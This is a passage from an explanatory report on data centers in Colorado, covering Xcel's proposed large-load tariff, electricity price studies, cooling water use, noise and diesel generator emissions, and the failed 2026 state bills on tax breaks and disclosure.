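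Courtney Fieldman, of the nonprofit Southwest Energy Efficiency Project, reviewed some of those calculations in testimony to the commission in August (*Answer Testimony of Courtney C. Fieldman*, 2026). Fieldman objects that the minimum bill and the exit fee both depend on the contract's current capacity. A data center could reserve 100 MW, let Xcel build for it, and then cut its reservation to 50 MW. Both charges would fall, but Xcel would still have to pay for what it had built. The data center would pay for the reduction, but Fieldman says the payment may not cover those costs.

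The payment for reducing a reservation prevents a company from escaping its original minimum through repeated reductions. Suppose the demand charge is $10 per kW each month and a data center has ten years left on a 100 MW contract. Its minimum bills would total $96 million. If it cuts its reservation in half, it pays $48 million for the reduction and still owes $48 million in minimum bills. If it then leaves, its exit fee equals whatever part of the second $48 million it has not yet paid. Xcel collects $96 million whether the company keeps its full reservation, halves it, or halves it and then leaves.

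Fieldman's stronger argument is that the minimum may be too low. It covers only 80 percent of the reserved capacity, and power lines usually last much longer than 15 years. In one Xcel scenario with 2,000 MW of new demand, strengthening the transmission network would cost about $124 million a year. Even if every data center used all its reserved power, the standard transmission charges would bring in about $95 million a year, leaving a gap of $29 million.

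Other customers might not have to pay that $29 million. Xcel says it will charge large customers at least the full additional cost of serving them, and the monthly share for common upgrades may close the gap. The figure comes from one of four scenarios, and Fieldman's testimony suggests that at least one of the others begins with a surplus. Still, the scenario illustrates why an ordinary rate may not be enough, and the commission should require Xcel to show how it would recover the difference.

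If a company reduces its reservation, Fieldman wants it to pay the full remaining cost of the equipment Xcel built for it. Fieldman also asks the commission to keep any shortfall from being passed on to households and small businesses. Unless Xcel's shareholders paid the shortfall, other large customers could have to pay it. One of them, the Climax Molybdenum Company, which runs two Colorado mines, has joined the case partly because it fears having to pay for data centers.

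Another proposal would give data centers a credit against the minimum bill if they reduced their demand when Xcel asked. This could help everyone, since a utility needs fewer plants if its largest customers can use less on the hottest afternoons. But if the credit is worth more than Xcel saves, other customers could end up paying the difference, which the minimum bill is supposed to prevent.

Fieldman also points out that the draft contract doesn't specify where Xcel will measure a data center's capacity. If Xcel measures only the power from the grid, a company with its own generators might stay below 50 MW and avoid the tariff, even though it could suddenly need more power from Xcel if those generators failed.

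### What the industry wants, and where the case stands

The Data Center Coalition told the Colorado Public Utilities Commission that the tariff could substantially affect its members' costs, according to the commission's *Interim Commission Decision Establishing Parties* (2026). The coalition wants to help the commission judge whether the terms are fair and do not discriminate against data centers. Google, which already has facilities on Xcel's system, said the outcome could affect where it builds and what it pays at those facilities. The decision's summary does not give the longest contract or the highest minimum bill that either would accept.

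Some of Xcel's other business customers are also in the case. Walmart buys about 150 million kWh a year for its 53 stores and related facilities in Xcel's territory, less than the Parker building alone would use at full power. Energy Outreach Colorado, which runs assistance programs for low-income households, worries that those households will need more help if data centers do not pay their full costs.

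In an early dispute, Xcel asked the commission to let only commissioners, their staff and the state consumer advocate see information about individual large customers, including their locations and expected demand. Google agreed, arguing that a leak could reveal companies' plans to their competitors. Western Resource Advocates, an environmental group, replied that it could not estimate a project's cost without knowing whether the project was in the Denver area, where transmission is already constrained.

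The commission mostly sided with Western Resource Advocates in its June decision. Groups that do not compete with Xcel or the data centers can see locations and demand forecasts if they sign confidentiality agreements, but Xcel may withhold the customers' names. This was a sensible compromise, because outside experts need to know where the new demand will be to test a claim that other customers are protected.

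In the same decision, the commission directed Xcel to work out a schedule with the other parties. Xcel had wanted the tariff to take effect on May 3, but at the end of April the commission suspended it for 120 days. The commission later said it wanted the evidentiary hearing to finish by October 28, with any settlement terms due at least two weeks before the hearing began. The public could comment at sessions on August 25 and October 20. It is unclear whether the commission has made a final decision.

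Minnesota regulators approved a tariff from Xcel on May 15, with a 15-year minimum contract and an 80 percent demand charge for customers that leave early, according to Fresh Energy's *Regulatory Update* (2026). They also required a separate rate class for data centers, which should make it easier to assign costs to them in later cases.

In October, after the tariff was approved, the Minnesota Attorney General's Office (2026) warned in *Attorney General Ellison's office raises concerns about energy costs and transparency* that a Google data center in Pine Island could cost Xcel's customers "billions," although state law is supposed to shield them from data centers' electricity costs. The warning is about future costs and is not evidence that bills have risen, but it suggests that a long contract and a minimum bill are not enough to reassure the officials who represent customers.

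### Why CORE is outside Xcel's tariff

The Colorado tariff would govern only Xcel's customers, and the commission cannot extend it to CORE, whose board sets its own rates. Unlike Xcel's customers, CORE members in Parker can vote for their utility's board. But the hearing process that let Fieldman examine Xcel's figures does not cover Flexential's agreement.

The tariff might not have applied to the Parker building even if Xcel had served it. The building's 22.5 MW is less than half the 50 MW threshold, although new customers between 20 and 50 MW may also be subject to the tariff, according to the commission's newsletter. CoreSite's Denver campus is in Xcel's territory, but its first phase needs only about 18 MW, so the tariff would probably not cover it unless Xcel counts the whole planned campus.

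Tri-State Generation and Transmission Association, which supplies power to 40 member cooperatives in four states, proposed a common tariff for data centers and other large users in their territories. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission rejected it on October 27, 2025, according to EPRI, an electricity research institute. The commission concluded that the tariff regulated retail rates, which only states may do. As a result, protections for other customers in Colorado could differ from one cooperative to the next.

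Cooperative boards can still adopt strong terms, as Longmont can through its city-owned utility. The South Carolina cooperatives' data center rate applies to data centers of 20 MW or more, and the same threshold would cover the Parker building.

United Power, a cooperative on the northern Front Range, wants to serve large customers that would also depend on Xcel's transmission lines. It told the commission that Xcel's proposal is unclear about how to treat these customers. If the commission does not settle this, either the cooperative's members or Xcel's customers could pay for upgrades that a data center needs.

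### What studies of electricity prices have found

The Institute for Energy Research, a nonprofit in Washington, D.C., found no statistically significant link between data center concentration and electricity rate increases from 2015 to 2025 or from 2021 to 2025, according to Kiera Sheehan in Complete Colorado. Sheehan concluded that future increases would depend more on policy than on data centers.

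*Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026), a study by the energy consultancy E3, compared rate increases with changes in demand. Rates rose least in states with growing demand, including demand from data centers. California and New York had some of the largest rate increases even though their demand fell. This fits the first row of the worked example, where a new customer helps pay for the existing system. It also fits the problem utilities face when demand shrinks and they have to cover the same fixed costs with fewer sales.

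Neither comparison proves that data centers lower bills or leave them unchanged. Companies prefer to build where electricity is cheap and plentiful, so low rates may attract data centers instead of resulting from them. Wildfires, fuel prices and state energy policies also affect rates. With only about 50 states, a real but moderate effect could be statistically insignificant. The two periods in the institute's study also overlap, so they are not independent tests.

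A state's average rate might also stay level while large customers pay less and households pay more. The Colorado dispute is mainly about how a utility divides costs among its own customers, and comparisons between states are poorly suited to measuring that.

The evidence that data centers can raise other customers' costs is more direct in PJM, the wholesale electricity market that includes much of the Mid-Atlantic. Utilities there pay power plants to be available in future years. E3 found that data center growth, plant retirements and changes to the market's rules were among the factors pushing those payments up. When many data centers arrive faster than companies can build plants, the price rises and every plant in the market receives it, so other customers can pay more even if each data center pays for its own connection.

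PJM's experience doesn't apply directly to Colorado, where state regulators review Xcel's plans for new plants. The more obvious danger in Colorado is that Xcel will build too much for customers who leave or never come. But both cases show why a data center's payment for local lines, which Flexential emphasized in Parker, may cover only some of what the data center costs the system.

The studies also cover a period with far fewer large data centers than utilities now expect. One directory puts the combined capacity of Colorado's existing data centers at 384 MW, while Xcel says it needs 950 MW of new generation for large customers within five years. A utility usually recovers the cost of a new plant over decades, so rates through 2025 are weak evidence about plants it has yet to build.

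It is also too early to know how well the new tariffs work. E3 counted at least 38 since 2018, and 30 of them began in 2025 or 2026. Most have not been in effect long enough for a data center to reach its full demand, let alone leave early and test the exit fee. Regulators are also tending to set higher size thresholds, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory research reported in *Large-load tariffs increasingly rely on upfront payments, exit fees, ramp schedules* (Martucci, 2026). Higher thresholds focus the rules on the customers that could do the most damage, but a building of Parker's size is then more likely to fall outside them.

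## Water, noise and generator exhaust

A data center can raise electric bills for anyone who shares its utility. Its noise and generator exhaust mostly affect neighbors, while heavy water use affects everyone on the same supply. Water use depends heavily on the building's design. CoreSite's first building in north Denver needs slightly less power than Flexential's in Parker, but it will probably use about 70 times as much water.

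### How cooling uses water

Data centers usually carry heat away from their servers with chilled air or fluid. The effect on the water supply depends on how that heat leaves the building. In evaporative cooling, warm water runs through a tower, where some of it evaporates and carries heat away, so the operator has to keep adding water. In closed-loop cooling, the fluid stays in sealed pipes while fans blow outdoor air across them, as in a car radiator.

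A company can recirculate its water and still use a lot. CoreSite recirculates water where it can, according to its *DE3 Construction*, but about 75 percent of its cooling water evaporates.

CoreSite says it chose evaporative cooling in Denver because it uses less electricity. In Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimates summarized by Vilonen and colleagues, air-cooled chillers use no water but a lot of electricity, while chillers with cooling towers use less electricity but a lot of water. Some newer systems use relatively little of both by piping liquid directly to the servers and spraying water only in hot weather.

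### Forecasts in Parker and Denver, and water use in Aurora

Flexential's Jack Faunce told Douglas County's commissioners that the Parker building would use less than 600,000 gallons of water a year, mostly for bathrooms, break areas and landscaping. KOAA reports that he put a family of four's use at 125,000 gallons, so the building would use less than five such families. The forecast is plausible for a closed-loop system, which needs little water after the first fill.

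CoreSite expects its first building to use an average of 115,000 gallons of water a day, and up to 230,000 at full load. An earlier report, CPR News' *Does the AI boom threaten local air quality?* (2025), put the maximum at 275,000. The often-quoted figure of 805,000 gallons a day is for all three planned buildings at full load.

| Data center | Cooling | Gallons a year | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
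| Aurora's data centers, average | Varies | 6 million | Utility's figure for operating sites |
| Flexential, Parker | Closed-loop | Under 600,000 | Company forecast |
| Global AI, Weld County | Closed-loop | 6,500 after the first fill | Company forecast |
| CoreSite, first building | Evaporative | 42 million | Company forecast of average use |
| CoreSite, first building | Evaporative | 84 million | Company maximum |
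| CoreSite, all three buildings | Evaporative | 294 million | Company maximum |

Only the Aurora figure describes data centers already in operation. The average one there uses about 500,000 gallons of water a month, mostly to irrigate the grounds, according to Sentinel Colorado's *Aurora considers targeted regulations for new data centers amidst growing concerns*. The city's nine data centers together account for 0.3 percent of its water demand. The general manager of Aurora's water utility told Axios that Aurora's standards already effectively excluded data centers that rely heavily on evaporation (*Aurora mulls data center limits*, 2026).

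Aurora's experience is good evidence that Colorado data centers can run without straining a city's water supply. It is also a reason to check Flexential's forecast for Parker, because the average Aurora site uses ten times as much water as the company expects to use there. The Parker campus covers 17 acres, so watering its landscaping could use more water than cooling does.

### The 5-million-gallon figure

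Opponents of hyperscale data centers often cite water use of 5 million gallons a day. That is about 3,000 times Flexential's forecast and applies to a very different kind of project. The Federation of American Scientists uses an average of 1.8 liters of water per kWh, or about 1.1 million gallons a day for every 100 MW. At that rate, a data center would have to draw almost 440 MW around the clock to use 5 million gallons a day. A smaller one might use that much on a very hot day, when evaporation is highest.

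The figure is therefore a reasonable warning about an enormous campus with evaporative cooling, but it is of little use for judging Parker or a large campus with closed-loop cooling. The federation itself estimates that five proposed hyperscale data centers could use as much water as all the households in Fort Collins and Grand Junction. That estimate has the same limitation, because it applies the average rate to every site. The federation notes that two data centers in Colorado Springs, including Project Taurus, are intended to use no water.

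### Drought and the water used by power plants

Even small amounts of water can be contentious in a dry year. Aurora resident Timothy Elkins asked Denver7 why the city was planning another data center during "such a drought." Lochbuie Mayor Jamie Jeffrey points out that Colorado depends heavily on mountain snowpack and that the Colorado River system has been overburdened for years.

Drought strengthens the case against evaporative cooling. A city can tell residents and businesses to stop watering lawns, but a data center with cooling towers needs water most on hot days and cannot go without it for long. CoreSite plans to store a 12-hour supply on site, according to a company sales sheet. Aurora's data centers use most of their water for landscaping, and the city could restrict that use.

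Jeffrey McFarland, another Aurora resident, warned that a closed-loop system could leak. Even if Global AI lost its entire first fill of 65,000 gallons, that would be less than CoreSite expects to use on an average day, though neighbors would have reason to ask what was in the fluid.

Flexential's forecast leaves out the water that power plants use to generate its electricity. Coal and gas plants need water for cooling, and hydroelectric reservoirs lose it to evaporation. Vilonen and colleagues cite Lawrence Berkeley estimates that US data centers consumed 66 billion liters on site in 2023 and nearly 800 billion through their electricity use. (The memo converts 66 billion liters to more than 500,000 acre-feet, which is about ten times too many.)

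Data centers used roughly 176 billion kWh that year, so generating each kWh took about 4.5 liters (1.2 gallons) of water. At that rate, generating electricity for the Parker building at full power would take about 235 million gallons a year, almost 400 times what Flexential expects to use on site. The real amount could be much lower, because wind and solar power use almost no water and CORE's power mix differs from the national average. But even a tenth of the 235 million gallons would be nearly 40 times Flexential's forecast.

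Closed-loop cooling saves water overall, even if it uses more electricity. CoreSite's building would use about 2 liters of water on site for each kWh at full load. If a closed-loop system needed an extra 0.1 kWh for every kWh of computing, power plants would use about 0.45 liters more at the national average rate of water use, less than a quarter of the water saved on site. The plants may also draw on a different river, which gives a town short of water more reason to prefer closed-loop cooling.

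### What 65 and 80 decibels mean

The decibel scale is logarithmic. An increase of 10 decibels means ten times as much sound energy, which people hear as roughly twice as loud. Outdoors, sound from a single machine falls by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles, so a decibel figure is hard to interpret without the distance at which it was measured. Walls or hills can reduce the sound further.

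Faunce said the Parker building would produce 65 decibels with its generators off and 80 decibels "at 25 feet from the property" with them on. He gave no distance for the 65-decibel figure. If both figures are for the same distance, the building would produce about 30 times as much sound energy with the generators on and seem nearly three times as loud.

He probably meant 25 feet beyond the property line, the minimum distance for measuring noise under Colorado law. If the level there were 80 decibels and the generators were 200 feet inside the line, it would fall to about 58 decibels half a mile away over open ground. If he meant 25 feet from the generators, it would fall to about 40. Some homes and preschools are less than half a mile from the site.

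Gail McDonnell complained to the commissioners that residents can call the police about a barking dog but not about a data center. Legal limits do exist, although they vary:

| Rule | Day | Night | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado law, residential zones | 55 | 50 | A |
| Colorado law, light industrial zones | 70 | 65 | A |
| Weld County, data centers | 65 | 65 | C |
| Rush County, Indiana, data centers | 60 | 45 | A |
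| Aurora, Illinois, data centers | 56 | 46 | Not stated |

The Indiana limits are from Rush County (2026), and the Illinois limits are from IPM Newsroom's *How Aurora and DeKalb are dealing with data centers*. At night, a constant 65 decibels at the measuring point would exceed both sets of limits, as well as Colorado's limit for residential zones. It would just meet Colorado's limit for light industrial zones. Flexential should say which limit it is designing for.

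### Why neighbors complain about a hum

Cooling fans and chillers run day and night, and much of their noise is low-pitched. Most noise rules use the A scale, or dB(A), which gives less weight to low-pitched sounds because human ears are less sensitive to them. The federation says this scale can understate data center noise by more than 10 decibels compared with the C scale that Weld County uses. A hum that measures 65 decibels on the A scale could therefore reach more than 75 on the C scale and exceed Weld County's limit.

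Residents also cannot tell from a whole-day noise average whether they will hear a steady hum at night, because traffic may drown it out in the afternoon but not at 3 a.m.

There is still little research on how much this hum harms people. A memo by Vilonen and colleagues describes a 2025 study in Northern Virginia that found afternoon noise averaged 28.0 decibels in neighborhoods 200 feet from data centers and 22.3 decibels two miles away. Both averages seem implausibly quiet for a suburb in the afternoon, so the 5.7-decibel difference is more useful than either level. The memo also cites research linking long exposure to low-frequency noise with poorer reasoning and well-being, but that research was not specific to data centers.

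Neighbors' experiences of data center noise differ widely. Residents of Loudoun County could hear a data center with their windows closed, and some reported anxiety and lost sleep, according to *Data Center Boom Leads to Noise Disruptions in Loudoun County, Virginia* (2024). In Garland, Texas, a visiting county judge found that noise from ground-level chillers without sound walls could not be heard from about 50 yards away (Olney Enterprise's *Judge Graham Reports ‘No Audible Noise’ at Garland Data Centers*). One visit cannot rule out noise at other hours, but it suggests a data center need not be audible across a neighborhood.

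### Why the generators burn diesel

When the grid fails, batteries typically keep the servers running until generators start. Diesel generators are well suited to backup power because they start quickly and operators can store the fuel on site. CoreSite plans to keep 24 hours' worth of fuel at its Denver building.

The engines also need regular tests. In Oregon, data centers run each generator about 12 hours a year for maintenance, according to OPB's *How we reported the story about emissions from data center generators* (2026). CoreSite says generators at its other locations run as few as 10 hours a year on average. Generator exhaust contains fine particles, carbon monoxide and nitrogen oxides, which help form ozone. Oldham notes that the International Agency for Research on Cancer classifies diesel exhaust as carcinogenic to humans.

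Colorado's Air Pollution Control Division, part of the state health department, issues permits for the larger generators. Its *Construction Permit* (2025) for CoreSite covers 14 engines of 5,040 horsepower each. CoreSite may test only two at a time, between 7 a.m. and 7 p.m., for up to 25 hours per engine each year. It may not run them to save money on electricity unless it installs cleaner engines and applies again.

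The permit allows 24.9 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. It also contains the engine manufacturer's emission rates, from which one can estimate what different uses would produce:

| Use of all 14 generators at full load | Nitrogen oxides |
|---|---|
| Ten hours each | 4.6 tons |
| 25 hours each, the limit for testing | 11.6 tons |
| A 24-hour blackout | 11.1 tons |
| About 54 hours, when the yearly fuel limit runs out | 24.9 tons |

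Routine tests should produce less pollution than these figures suggest, because the engines often run at lower loads, where they emit less per gallon of fuel. CoreSite had also installed only six of the 14 engines by late June, according to its *DE3 Construction Update* (2026). It plans to have all 14 when the building is fully built out.

The permit sets no yearly tonnage limit for fine particles, the pollutant that worries many neighbors. The federal standard for these engines allows 0.2 grams per horsepower-hour, so burning the full fuel allowance at maximum load would produce roughly 0.8 tons a year. That is much less than the nitrogen oxide emissions, but the stacks are close to homes and a clinic.

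### Adding exhaust to Elyria-Swansea's air

CoreSite told a Denver council committee in 2024 that a data center is not very different from a big office building "99% of the time." This fairly describes how rarely the generators run, but residents are more concerned about the exhaust when they do, because the local air is already polluted.

Elyria-Swansea has more air toxics than 93 percent of Colorado's census tracts and more particulate pollution than any other, according to an environmental justice summary that CoreSite filed with the state. CPR News reports that a state-funded health study published in February 2025 found a significantly higher rate of asthma hospitalizations there than in Denver as a whole. The study concluded that air pollution probably contributes to the area's higher childhood asthma rates. Julia Mote, who lives above the health clinic near the data center, said pollution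 leaves a black film on her windows.

CoreSite's generators did not exist when researchers collected the data, so none of this pollution came from them. Given these figures, though, the same generator may do more harm here than in a place with cleaner air and fewer sick residents.

The state recognized that the neighborhood was overburdened but did not require cleaner engines. Its permit classifies the area as a "Cumulatively Impacted Community," a designation that requires reasonably available pollution controls. The division decided that Tier 2, the ordinary federal standard for emergency engines, met that requirement. Residents had requested Tier 4 engines, which emit much less.

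Diesel engines can be fitted with selective catalytic reduction, which removes nitrogen oxides from exhaust. EdgeConneX proposed it for 15 of 19 new engines at its site in a suburban Douglas County business park, according to the Colorado Department of Public Health and Environment's *Draft Air Permit* (2026). The state should have a good reason for not requiring the same equipment across the street from a clinic.

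### What operating generators emit

Data centers usually pollute far less than their permits allow. A Virginia Commonwealth University study of 138 data centers in Northern Virginia found that generator emissions were about 4 to 7 percent of the permitted total, according to VCU News' *Northern Virginia data center air pollution rivals power plant emissions*. If CoreSite's building follows that pattern, it will emit 1 to 2 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. But some of the Virginia sites reached 30 percent or more of their limits, and data centers already produced 11 percent of the nitrogen oxides from the region's stationary sources.

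Long outages are the main danger with generator exhaust. The environmental activist Erin Brockovich wrote that Virginia fined Microsoft $2.4 million after a substation failure in 2025 forced a data center to run 62 generators for a week. If CoreSite ran all 14 of its generators, even at half load, it would use up its permit's yearly fuel allowance in about four days.

A widely cited national estimate from researchers at the University of California, Riverside, and Caltech links data centers to as many as 1,300 premature deaths a year by 2030. It includes pollution from the power plants that supply them, so it cannot show how much harm one building's generators do. Google, Microsoft and Meta say it overstates generator use. Shaolei Ren, who co-wrote the study, told CPR News that companies should analyze health effects before choosing a site and build away from vulnerable communities.

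Limits on exhaust also depend on companies waiting for their permits before they build. In October 2026 the state accused QTS of building a second data center in Aurora and starting a third without the required air permit. The company had a permit for 40 generators and had asked to add 98, according to The Denver Focal's *State Regulators Allege QTS Aurora Data Center Built Without Required Air Permits* (2026). Regulators also cited QTS for violating the permits for its existing generators. QTS says it had the approvals it needed for the work under way. An inspector saw the second building in July, and construction on the third had begun by September, so the state's first warning evidently did not stop the work.

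### Which disclosures would help

Colorado has better evidence about water than about noise or exhaust, because utilities meter water. The federation wants data centers that use 10 MW or more to report their water and electricity use every month. It suggests combining some results by county to protect trade secrets, but county totals would be much less useful to neighbors. A water report should cover a single site, separate cooling from irrigation, and include the highest daily use as well as the monthly total.

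The 10 MW threshold could also miss the buildings that residents are arguing about, because the federation bases it on average consumption. CoreSite's 18 MW building would average 9 MW if it ran at half its capacity, as the company's data centers typically do, and Flexential is opening only 9 MW at first. A threshold based on planned capacity would cover both.

Much of the necessary record on exhaust will already exist. CoreSite must log each engine's hours and keep monthly records of fuel use and emissions, but it has to show them to the state only on request. Publishing them would cost little. However, the emissions figures will be calculated from the manufacturer's rates, and the initial test required by the permit measures only how dark the smoke is.

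Ana Varela of the GES Coalition wants air monitors along the property line, and the federation recommends them for data centers of at least 10 MW within three miles of homes, schools or farms. In Elyria-Swansea a monitor would also pick up traffic and refinery pollution, so researchers would need to compare its readings with the wind direction and with engine logs showing when the generators ran.

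The petition *Stop the Flexential data center in Parker, Colorado* asks for independent studies of noise, emissions, water and power. The noise study is the most urgent because the neighborhood's existing sound levels can't be measured once the cooling equipment is running. Flexential's web page *Denver-Parker Data Center* lists the first 9 MW as available from the second quarter of 2027. The best noise study would measure sound outside the nearest homes at night, on both the A and C scales, before the building opens and again when it is busy.

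## Whether the state or each community should set the rules

Senate Bill 26-102 would have required some of the disclosures that neighbors want by making large data centers report their water use, electricity use and generator hours every year. It died in committee on May 11, 2026, four days after a rival bill that offered data centers a tax exemption. Legislators plan to try again in January 2027.

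### A tax exemption with conditions

The Colorado General Assembly's rival bill, *House Bill 26-1030*, would have let approved companies buy servers, cooling systems and batteries free of state sales and use tax for 20 years, with a possible ten-year extension. It required each company to commit to at least $250 million of such purchases within five years. It set no minimum for megawatts or jobs, but required new jobs to pay at least 110 percent of the county's average wage. The bill also required closed-loop or waterless cooling, and diesel generators that met the Tier 4 standard or had equipment to remove nitrogen oxides.

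A nine-member state authority would have approved applicants. If the authority later revoked a company's certificate for breaking its commitments, the company would have had to repay all the tax it had saved.

The bill did less for other electricity customers. A utility would have had 60 days to show that a data center would not unreasonably raise those customers' costs, but the authority could have approved the exemption even if the utility missed the deadline. For customers of 100 MW or more, regulated utilities could have used a faster process to get new power plants approved, and outside groups would have had only ten days to join those cases.

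Colorado's sales tax is 2.9 percent, so the exemption would have saved a company $7.25 million on $250 million of purchases. Cities and counties could still have charged their own sales taxes unless they chose to adopt the exemption.

### What the exemption would have cost

The bill's fiscal note, Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *Data Center & Utility Modernization* (2026), estimated that the state would lose $4.4 million in sales and use tax in the 2026–27 budget year, $29.0 million the next year and $59.1 million the year after. Staff assumed that three data centers would qualify in 2027, five in 2028 and seven in 2029, each investing $500 million.

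The first two estimates equal a 2.9 percent tax on all the assumed purchases, so they appear to be based on every data center coming to Colorado even without the exemption. If the exemption attracted some of them, the state would have lost less revenue. But the cost would have kept growing as more companies qualified and replaced their servers tax-free.

Low-income families could have lost more than the state. The size of two Colorado tax credits, the family affordability credit and an expanded earned income credit, depends on state revenue. Staff calculated that the $29.0 million revenue loss would reduce those credits by $105.8 million, more than three times what data centers would have gained that year. The state could not have spent the difference, because the Taxpayer's Bill of Rights (TABOR), a constitutional limit on state revenue, would have required refunding it to taxpayers generally.

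The fiscal note also describes a similar exemption in Illinois. The companies behind six data centers that qualified there in 2020 promised to invest $1.7 billion and had reported investing about $3 billion by 2023. The figures do not show how much the companies would have invested without the exemption.

### Renewable power and full costs

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-102* offered no tax break. As introduced, it would have applied to new data centers with a peak load above 30 MW and to existing ones that added more than 30 MW. It would also have applied to several data centers with the same owner on one site if their combined peak load was above 60 MW.

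From 2031, operators would have had to obtain enough renewable electricity to match everything they used in a year. The Public Utilities Commission would also have decided how much of that electricity had to be matched hour by hour, which is much harder. Suppose a data center draws power at a steady rate and buys enough solar power to equal its total use, all of it generated in ten hours of daylight. Its use is 100 percent matched over the whole day but only 42 percent matched hour by hour, because it has no solar power for the other 14 hours.

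The bill would also have required a data center to pay in advance, or sign a contract of at least 15 years, for everything a utility built or bought to serve it. Unlike Xcel's proposed tariff, this rule would have applied to cooperatives and city-owned utilities.

| | HB26-1030 | SB26-102 |
|---|---|---|
| Who had to comply | Companies that chose to apply | All data centers above the threshold |
| Threshold | $250 million of purchases in five years | 30 MW |
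| State tax relief | 20 years, with a possible ten more | None as introduced |
| Diesel generators | Tier 4, or Tier 2 with added controls | Tier 4, with at most 50 hours of testing a year |
| Local zoning | No change | No large data centers as a use by right |

The bill would have required developers to have an independent study of the combined effects and a binding agreement with the community before building in neighborhoods that the state considers disproportionately affected by pollution. Residents of Elyria-Swansea asked CoreSite for much the same. The bill would not have covered CoreSite's first building, which needs about 18 MW, but it could have covered the whole campus later if the total passed 60 MW.

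### Whether the Parker data center would have qualified

SB26-102 would probably not have covered Flexential's building, since 22.5 MW is below the bill's 30 MW threshold. But one directory lists the 22.5 MW as power for the computers alone. If that is right, the building would exceed the threshold if its power usage effectiveness, the ratio of total power to computing power, were above 1.33. Starting construction before the bill passed would not have exempted the building, because the bill covered any data center above the threshold that opened after it became law.

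It is less certain whether Flexential would have met the $250 million threshold in HB26-1030. The building's reported cost is $192 million, but the bill counted only equipment bought from January 2027, not the shell of the building. The county's rebate estimate implies about $233 million of equipment, which would leave Flexential about $17 million short. However, the bill also let a company count its tenants' purchases, and a few large tenants could easily bring that much in servers.

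Flexential's project might not have qualified because of its timing. The bill applied where "the building or the purchase of equipment" began after it became law. Flexential had started the building earlier but would buy much of the equipment later, so the state would have had to decide whether meeting one condition was enough.

### Who supported each bill

Tech industry groups backed HB26-1030, and construction unions wanted incentives because data centers provide work for their members. Environmental and progressive groups opposed what they called "handouts," according to Kiowa County Press' *Bill to provide tax breaks for data centers reintroduced by Colorado lawmakers*. So did CUT, a taxpayers' group.

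Local governments were divided over SB26-102 at a March 18 hearing. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary For SB26-102* (2026), Boulder County Commissioner Claire Levy testified for the bill, and Kevin Ross, representing Weld County's commissioners, testified against it. Broomfield's city council and Colorado Counties Inc., an association of counties, wanted amendments. AARP Colorado and the GES Coalition's Alfonso Espino supported the bill. Unions of electricians, plumbers and pipefitters opposed it, as did the Data Center Coalition and several chambers of commerce.

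The two bills drew 196 lobbyists working for 150 clients, according to Colorado Newsline's *Both Colorado data center bills rejected in final days* (2026). Cole, in *Colorado killed its only data center water bills*, counts 238 lobbyists and 221 clients from the same state records. The higher count may include lobbyists who only monitored the bills, such as Denver Water's.

Cole also reports that Tract, a company that buys land for data centers, spent $169,500 on lobbying, and that Vantage, the developer of Trident in Aurora, had five lobbyists opposing SB26-102. CORE, the cooperative that will supply the Parker building, registered its opposition on the day the bill failed. CORE would have had to follow the bill's contract rules for any data center above the threshold, but its reasons for opposing the bill are unclear.

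### How the compromise failed

State Representative Alex Valdez, a Denver Democrat, sponsored HB26-1030 and chaired the House committee considering it. He could not find enough votes, and on May 7 he asked the committee to postpone the bill indefinitely, which kills a bill for the session. The committee agreed 11–2, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary For HB26-1030* (2026).

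State Senator Cathy Kipp, the Fort Collins Democrat behind SB26-102, then spent the weekend trying to combine the bills. The new version would have given tax incentives to two data centers a year from 2029 through 2034, 12 in all, according to *Why Did the Data Center Bill Have to Die?* (Best, 2026). Staff had expected 15 to qualify under HB26-1030 in its first three years. The compromise kept the community review and would have required builders to hire union trades.

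The new text of Kipp's bill went out at about 10 p.m. on Sunday, May 10, for a hearing the next afternoon. Kipp thought she had the votes when she arrived on Monday, but found union representatives lobbying against the bill. County commissioners were also texting Senator Byron Pelton, a former Logan County commissioner, that the bill was not ready. The committee postponed it 9–0 at Kipp's request.

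Kipp blamed the unions. They said nobody had consulted them, which she denied. Best found that some utilities also considered the hourly matching impossible, and that local governments thought the bill intruded on their power to decide where data centers go. Governor Jared Polis's staff had begun pushing for a deal only after Valdez's bill died.

The late rewrite explains much of the failure, since few legislators will vote for a large bill they received the night before. But an earlier draft might have failed too. Senator Lisa Cutter, who chaired the committee, said her emails were "overwhelmingly against any kind of incentives," while the unions would not accept a bill with smaller incentives.

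Kipp cited a poll for the environmental group Conservation Colorado in which 91 percent of likely voters supported "common-sense rules" to protect ratepayers, communities and natural resources. Best was puzzled that the same poll gave a "net" figure of 82 percent, but the two figures are consistent if 9 percent disagreed and the pollster subtracted them from the 91 percent. The poll is weak evidence that voters support any particular bill, because few people oppose rules described as "common-sense" and the statement did not mention renewable power or 15-year contracts.

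### The case for statewide rules

The Denver Gazette's *Colorado lawmakers kill both major data center bills* (2026) reported that the bills' failure left regulation to the Public Utilities Commission. The state health department issues permits for generators, but neither agency limits how much water a data center uses or how close it can be to homes. Local governments still make those decisions, and many have adopted temporary moratoria.

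A town may struggle to write good rules before its moratorium ends. Few small towns can afford the outside help that Denver has hired, and a developer who has worked in several states will know far more about data centers than a part-time council.

SB26-102 directed the state's Department of Local Affairs to publish model codes on zoning, noise, water and public hearings that any local government could copy. Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *Large-Load Data Centers* (2026) put the cost of consultants at $400,000, the same amount Denver is spending for itself alone.

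Local rules also let developers look for the most lenient place. Supporters of SB26-102 said developers were already "shopping around" for rural communities that would offer tax breaks, according to NRDC's *New Data Center Bill Provides Consumer, Environmental Protections*. Barbara Vasquez, of the Western Colorado Alliance, argued that rural communities would lose the most without state rules, because water is scarce and their electric bills are already high.

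Under a statewide minimum, a company that Longmont refused could still go to Weld County, but it would have to meet the same basic standards there. The Federation of American Scientists' *Standardize Data Center Development to Benefit Colorado Communities* (2026) proposes requiring data centers to be clean, flexible and efficient.

Electricity is the state's best reason to act. Parker's council approved Flexential's building, but CORE's members in other towns, who had no vote in Parker, share the electric system that will serve it. A council has less reason to be careful about a data center's costs when it gains the revenue and customers elsewhere share those costs.

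### The case for local choice

A statewide rule can also suit one community and harm another. A 30 MW data center would equal about 15 percent of Longmont's summer peak demand, but Xcel is preparing to serve a 177 MW campus in Aurora. Aurora already discourages evaporative cooling through its own water standards. Weld County has industrial land and experience with oil and gas, while most of the land Boulder County controls is rural or mountainous.

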